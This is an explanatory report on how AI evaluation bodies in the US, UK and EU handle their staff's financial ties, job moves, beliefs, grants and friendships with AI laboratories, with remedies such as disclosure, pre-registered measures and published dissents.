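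## How do the AI bodies handle their staff's ties to laboratories and movements?

Ordinary conflict-of-interest rules are less drastic than Collin Burns's removal from the US unit. They cover what recruits still own or hope to earn, and they bar recruits from certain decisions but otherwise let them work.

### The rules for a recruit from a laboratory

A researcher who leaves a laboratory to test models for the US government may still own shares in the laboratory and may want to go back one day. She would be subject to 18 U.S.C. 208, the criminal law that also covers the FDA's advisers. The United States Code's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009) bars federal employees from taking part "personally and substantially" in a matter in which they know they have a financial interest. Giving advice counts as taking part, so a tester isn't exempt just because her agency cannot block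 a model.

The law treats the interests of a tester's spouse, minor children and business partners as her own. It does the same for any company she is negotiating with about a job, so a tester who opened talks with OpenAI would have to stop working on its models. A strict rule makes sense once job talks begin, because credit-rating analysts who joined companies they had rated tended to be tough until their last year in the job.

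An employee who owns shares in her old laboratory need not sell them if she stays out of the matters they affect. That is hard in a field with so few companies, because evaluation bodies often compare one laboratory's model with another's. An official guide, *18 U.S.C. § 208*, explains that a financial interest disqualifies an employee only if it has a close causal link to the matter. A report on her old laboratory's new model probably meets that test, but it is less clear whether a bad score for a rival would.

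She could also get a waiver in advance, as some FDA advisers do. Anyone can ask her agency for a copy of the waiver, though the agency may withhold parts. Prosecutions are rare. TRAC, a project that collects federal enforcement records, lists two for the 2026 fiscal year on its page *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*.

Separate federal ethics regulations generally bar new officials for a year from matters involving a former employer, even if they own no shares in it, unless their agency makes an exception. Burns could presumably have run CAISI while someone else supervised its work on Anthropic. Because Anthropic is one of the main companies CAISI tests, this would have been awkward for a director, though not for a junior tester.

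The British rules leave more to the department. Civil servants must declare shares and other business interests that their official position could help them advance, then follow the department's instructions to keep, sell or manage them. For up to two years after they leave, they may need permission to take an outside job, and the department can impose a waiting period or a ban on lobbying. Breaking these rules is not normally a crime.

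The European Union's scientific panel advises the AI Office on general-purpose models. Its 60 members are outside experts rather than staff, but they can formally alert the office to a dangerous model, and some may test models themselves, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), members may not work for an AI provider during their two-year term or have a contract with one that could affect their independence.

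An earlier draft would have required members to have no conflicts of interest. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025) notes that the final version narrowed this to independence from providers. Members must declare shares that could compromise their independence, but the article on independence neither requires them to sell those shares nor restricts their past or future jobs. The European Commission's published list of members includes Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI. The wording also leaves unclear whether an expert whose nonprofit tests models for a laboratory counts as independent.

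The EU is the most open, because it publishes every member's CV and declaration of interests. Members also sign a confidentiality declaration, and their duty of secrecy under the EU treaties continues after they leave. Secrecy matters a great deal in model testing because a laboratory that knew the questions could train its model on them. Even a former tester who keeps the questions secret can still remember what kind of task the government tends to set.

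### Ian Hogarth's agreement

*Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, is the best public record of how an AI evaluation body handled one person's conflicts of interest. Hogarth agreed the terms with the department's most senior official when he became chair of the UK taskforce in June 2023.

The department decided that four of Hogarth's investments fell directly within the taskforce's scope. He sold his shares in three of the companies, Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, and arranged to make no personal gain from the fourth, Stability AI. He also sold his investment in Faculty, although the department considered it out of scope. Selling it was wise, because the taskforce hired Faculty that same year. Hogarth had also agreed to stay out of purchasing decisions involving companies in which he had an interest.

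The chair sold holdings at their June 2023 prices. If a holding was worth £100,000 that month and £150,000 when he sold it, he would have received £100,000, so he could not profit from anything that happened after he became chair.

Hogarth missed out on $10 million or more by selling his Anthropic shares, according to NTV's *İngiltere hükümetindeki görevi için hissesini satmıştı. Milyonlarca doları kaçırdı* (2026). The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, according to The New York Times, and $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market in November 2026, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). At those valuations, $10,000 of shares could have grown to as much as $3 million, before dilution from later share issues. No government salary could compete with that, which is a good reason to make testers sell their shares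 and also a reason some people will refuse the job.

Hogarth remained a partner at Plural, an investment firm, and chair of a company called Phasecraft, and held several other directorships. He agreed to take no part in Plural's decisions to buy or sell companies within the institute's scope, and to have no direct economic interest in those companies. The agreement exempts funds in which he is a minority passive investor, so he could apparently still gain if such a fund owned an AI company. He also promised not to share the institute's confidential information with his outside interests, though outsiders can hardly check this.

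The declaration lists the AI companies in which he sold stakes and the boards he sits on, but not the size of his stakes, the dates of the sales, the buyers or the details of the Stability AI arrangement. He also has investments that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology judged irrelevant and did not name. The department first published the declaration in October 2024, 16 months after he started, so it was not available when The Citizens investigated the taskforce in 2023. The latest version, from February 2025, shows his term ending in December 2025, but The New York Times still described him as chair in May 2026.

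Much less is public about the people who run the tests. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2024) lists registers for boards, committees and people whom ministers appoint directly, which would leave out an ordinary tester. Publishing a junior researcher's savings would be intrusive, but the institute could publish how many testers own shares in laboratories and how often testers withdraw from a test, without naming anyone.

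### From the evaluation bodies to the laboratories

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AISI, oversaw its agreements to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release and left in February 2025, according to Insurance Journal (2025). She now heads beneficial deployments at Anthropic, according to Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly*.

If Kelly had negotiated with Anthropic while still in office, criminal law would have required her to withdraw from matters affecting it, unless she had a waiver. Neither account gives a date for the start of the talks or mentions any special restrictions. After she left, she came under section 207 of the United States Code's *Bribery, Graft, and Conflicts of Interest* (2012), which mainly restricts what former officials may do for a new employer in its dealings with the government. It permanently bans them from trying to influence the government, on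 someone else's behalf, over a specific matter they personally worked on. Kelly was therefore free to join Anthropic, but she probably could not have represented it when CAISI renegotiated the agreement she had overseen.

Her move is weak evidence that she favoured Anthropic in office. She left just after a change of president, when many officials need new jobs, and testing before release burdens a company as well as bringing it prestige.

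The best-known British case is Rishi Sunak, who founded UK AISI as prime minister and later became an adviser to Anthropic. Former ministers who took such jobs normally could not lobby the government for two years after leaving office, and could not use privileged information. NTV adds that some entrepreneurs who supported the institute's creation now work at Anthropic, but does not name them. None of these people tested models. There appears to be no public count of how many UK AISI testers have gone to work at laboratories, or how often the department made them wait before starting.

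A long wait would set an AI researcher back more than it would most officials, because the field changes fast. The effect on recruitment may therefore be larger for testers than the small one economists estimated for the whole federal workforce.

### Why the rules stop at money

A conflict rule works well for shares because an official can find out who owns them, order their sale and know when the conflict has gone. Such a rule misses hostility to a company, as Jacob Coxon's case shows. He resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accusing it and OpenAI of racing towards AI that improves itself. He still owned OpenAI shares, which he called "blood money" and later promised to donate to AI safety organisations. If he applied to test OpenAI's models while he held the shares, a conflict rule would exclude him because he might favour the company. Once he had given them away, the rule would let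 him in, although his hostility to the company would not have changed.

A government could ask applicants whether they expect AI to cause a catastrophe, but it would be unfair to reject people for their answers. Someone who has studied AI closely will probably have an opinion about its dangers, and the opinion may be correct. Applicants would also learn to hide their views, which would make their bias harder to correct. The formal case for hiring a tester with strong opinions depends on the minister knowing what those opinions are.

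The law also makes it harder to screen staff for their beliefs. British equality law protects philosophical beliefs at work. In Grainger v Nicholson (2009), an appeal tribunal held that a belief in man-made climate change could qualify for protection, but that an opinion based on the present state of information could not. By that reasoning, longtermism might count as a protected moral belief, while a forecast that AI will cause a disaster by 2030 might not. In Rutan v Republican Party of Illinois (1990), the US Supreme Court ruled that governments generally may not fill ordinary public jobs according to party loyalty. Beliefs about AI differ from party loyalty, but a test for them could easily become an indirect test of it.

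The most serious problem with a belief test may be political abuse. Successive presidents could use one to remove testers they consider too worried about AI or not worried enough. Robert F. Kennedy Jr. complained about conflicts of interest when he replaced the vaccine advisers, and the case shows how quickly a minister can change a committee's opinions on those grounds.

Nobody seems to have found a good rule for handling staff's ties to laboratories and movements. Wei and colleagues suggest several remedies for the revolving door, including stronger conflict reviews, better pay and AI training for ethics officials. They list no remedy for influence that works through shared identity, friendship or status, and call for more research.

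Managers can still judge how people behave. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) uses a distinction between "issue advocates", who choose evidence that supports a particular policy, and "honest brokers", who bring in evidence that widens the choice. The study examined 2,664 public comments on 40 US government consultations about AI. For comments of the same length, universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and legal sources than businesses did. Counting sources is a crude measure of honesty, since an advocate can cite a hundred papers that all support the same policy. But a manager could check whether a tester's reports include reassuring results and rival explanations, which would penalise slanted reports whatever the tester believed.

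### Grants, friendships and fellowships

Some ties, such as a past grant from a donor who fears AI catastrophe, fall between a shareholding and a belief. The donor usually gains no money from a harsh verdict on a model, so the US criminal law would not normally apply. The EU's ban covers AI companies but not donors, although a panel member would have to declare a grant that people could reasonably see as compromising.

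Disclosing such ties is practical. ARIA (2025), a British government agency that funds research, publishes a register of its programme directors' interests. It shows that David Dalrymple was a paid consultant to Survival and Flourishing, an organisation connected with philanthropic grants for AI safety, and an unpaid adviser to UK AISI. But ARIA's *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2026) leaves out personal shareholdings, which people declare only in private, so the public can learn more from it about a director's links to donors than about any AI shares they own.

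Several roles can also together create a conflict that no single role would. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) examines the case of Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the international AI safety report that the British government commissioned. In 2025 the government announced a £720,000 contract for Mila, the research institute Bengio founded, without holding a competition. The first reason it gave was his role as chair. Bengio also joined the advisory board of a British research programme that funds a project he leads. Kahl objects that the government could manage each role properly without anyone checking how the roles fit together. These facts do not show that Bengio influenced either award, and few scientists were better qualified to chair the report. A sensible rule would let him advise on the programme's direction but exclude him from any discussion of his own project or its competitors.

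Friendship is harder to regulate. The US criminal law covers an official's spouse but not friends, and the ethics regulations add only relatives, members of the household and organisations in which the official is active. AI safety is such a small field that a ban on testing the work of friends might leave nobody to do it. It would be more reasonable to expect testers to tell a manager about any close friends at the laboratory and have a colleague check the results.

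Philanthropic fellowships, such as those Open Philanthropy funded in Washington, pay fellows while they work in government. American officials may normally take their salary only from the government, but these postings are a legal exception. A fellow who depends on a donor for this year's wages, and perhaps next year's, has a stronger reason to please that donor than someone whose grant ended five years ago. Governments could remove that reason at modest cost by paying the salary themselves, without losing the fellow's skills.

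### Remedies for shared belief

Recruiting from several disciplines is probably the best remedy, because it also gives the body more people to choose from. The main drawback is that a psychologist or security engineer needs time to learn how language models work. There is some evidence for this approach at UK AISI, where a team led by the neuroscientist Chris Summerfield published the institute's sharpest criticism of research on scheming.

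EU law requires a mix of panel members with up-to-date expertise in different fields, including fundamental rights where appropriate. But the subjects the Commission highlights on the panel's page, such as cyberattacks, misuse and "emergent systemic risks", are much closer to the AI safety community's interests. In October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on loss of control, the monitoring of models and AI that improves itself. That was a reasonable choice after the break-in at Hugging Face, but it does not suggest that requiring several disciplines changes the agenda much by itself.

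Adding sceptics to review panels would expose shared assumptions more directly. Tran and colleagues cite a study of American congressional committees and think tanks in which only 5 percent of the cited research papers were cited by both political sides. If AI experts are similarly divided, a panel from one camp may never read the other's best evidence. Reviews take time, though, and reviewers need access to secret tests and unreleased models. Using experienced testers as reviewers would make the shortage slightly worse, but a statistician could find many of the same mistakes.

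Sceptics also need some power over the outcome. The EU panel gives a minority of its members limited power. A third of the 60 members, or 20, can ask the Commission to demand information from a company, but sending a formal alert about a model takes a majority, or 31.

A body could also write down its predictions and main measure before a test. Suppose testers compare two equally dangerous models on 20 independent measures, each with a 5 percent chance of showing a false difference. The chance of at least one false difference is about 64 percent (1 − 0.95^20). A tester who expects danger might, in good faith, build the report around that result. Choosing the main measure in advance prevents this. It takes a few hours and needs no extra specialists, but it suits standard tests better than open-ended attempts to break a safeguard, where testers have to improvise. No AI evaluation body appears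 to publish such predictions regularly.

Publishing methods lets outsiders find errors and learn the work, which should ease the shortage of experts over time. UK AISI's free testing software offers some of these benefits, but The New York Times reports that the institute keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies. Some secrecy is necessary because a full account of a successful attack could help criminals. In the United States, a 2025 executive order directed agencies to rely on reproducible and transparent science, but a year later officials reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports on models.

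Dissents are easier to publish than attack methods, since a tester can often explain a disagreement without revealing how to misuse a model. The EU must publish the panel's opinions unless they contain confidential material, but its list of required documents does not include minority views. The main drawback is that a company could quote a dissent to discredit a sound report. Anonymous dissents would protect staff who fear for their careers, though in a small team colleagues would probably guess who wrote them.

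In-house training eases the shortage of expertise the most, and some of UK AISI's testers learned the work there. But training takes up senior researchers' time, and laboratories can then hire the trainees at several times the salary. It may also add little variety of opinion, because new staff learn their teachers' assumptions. A government that wanted independent testers would need teachers from more than one background.

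Protected tenure would make it safer to disagree with managers, ministers and laboratories. It would also make government jobs more attractive to people like the researchers who watched Burns lose his job, although it would not close the gap in pay. Japan's no-return rule also gave its nuclear regulators a reason to build a career in regulation. The EU panel offers weaker protection because the Commission decides every two years whether to renew its members. At least one UK AISI post was temporary.

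Permanent jobs could leave a body stuck for decades with people whose skills are out of date or whose beliefs turn out to be wrong. Fixed terms of about five years, with dismissal only for misconduct or poor work, would be a reasonable compromise. Testers could contradict a minister without being dismissed for it, and a new government could still gradually change the mix of staff.
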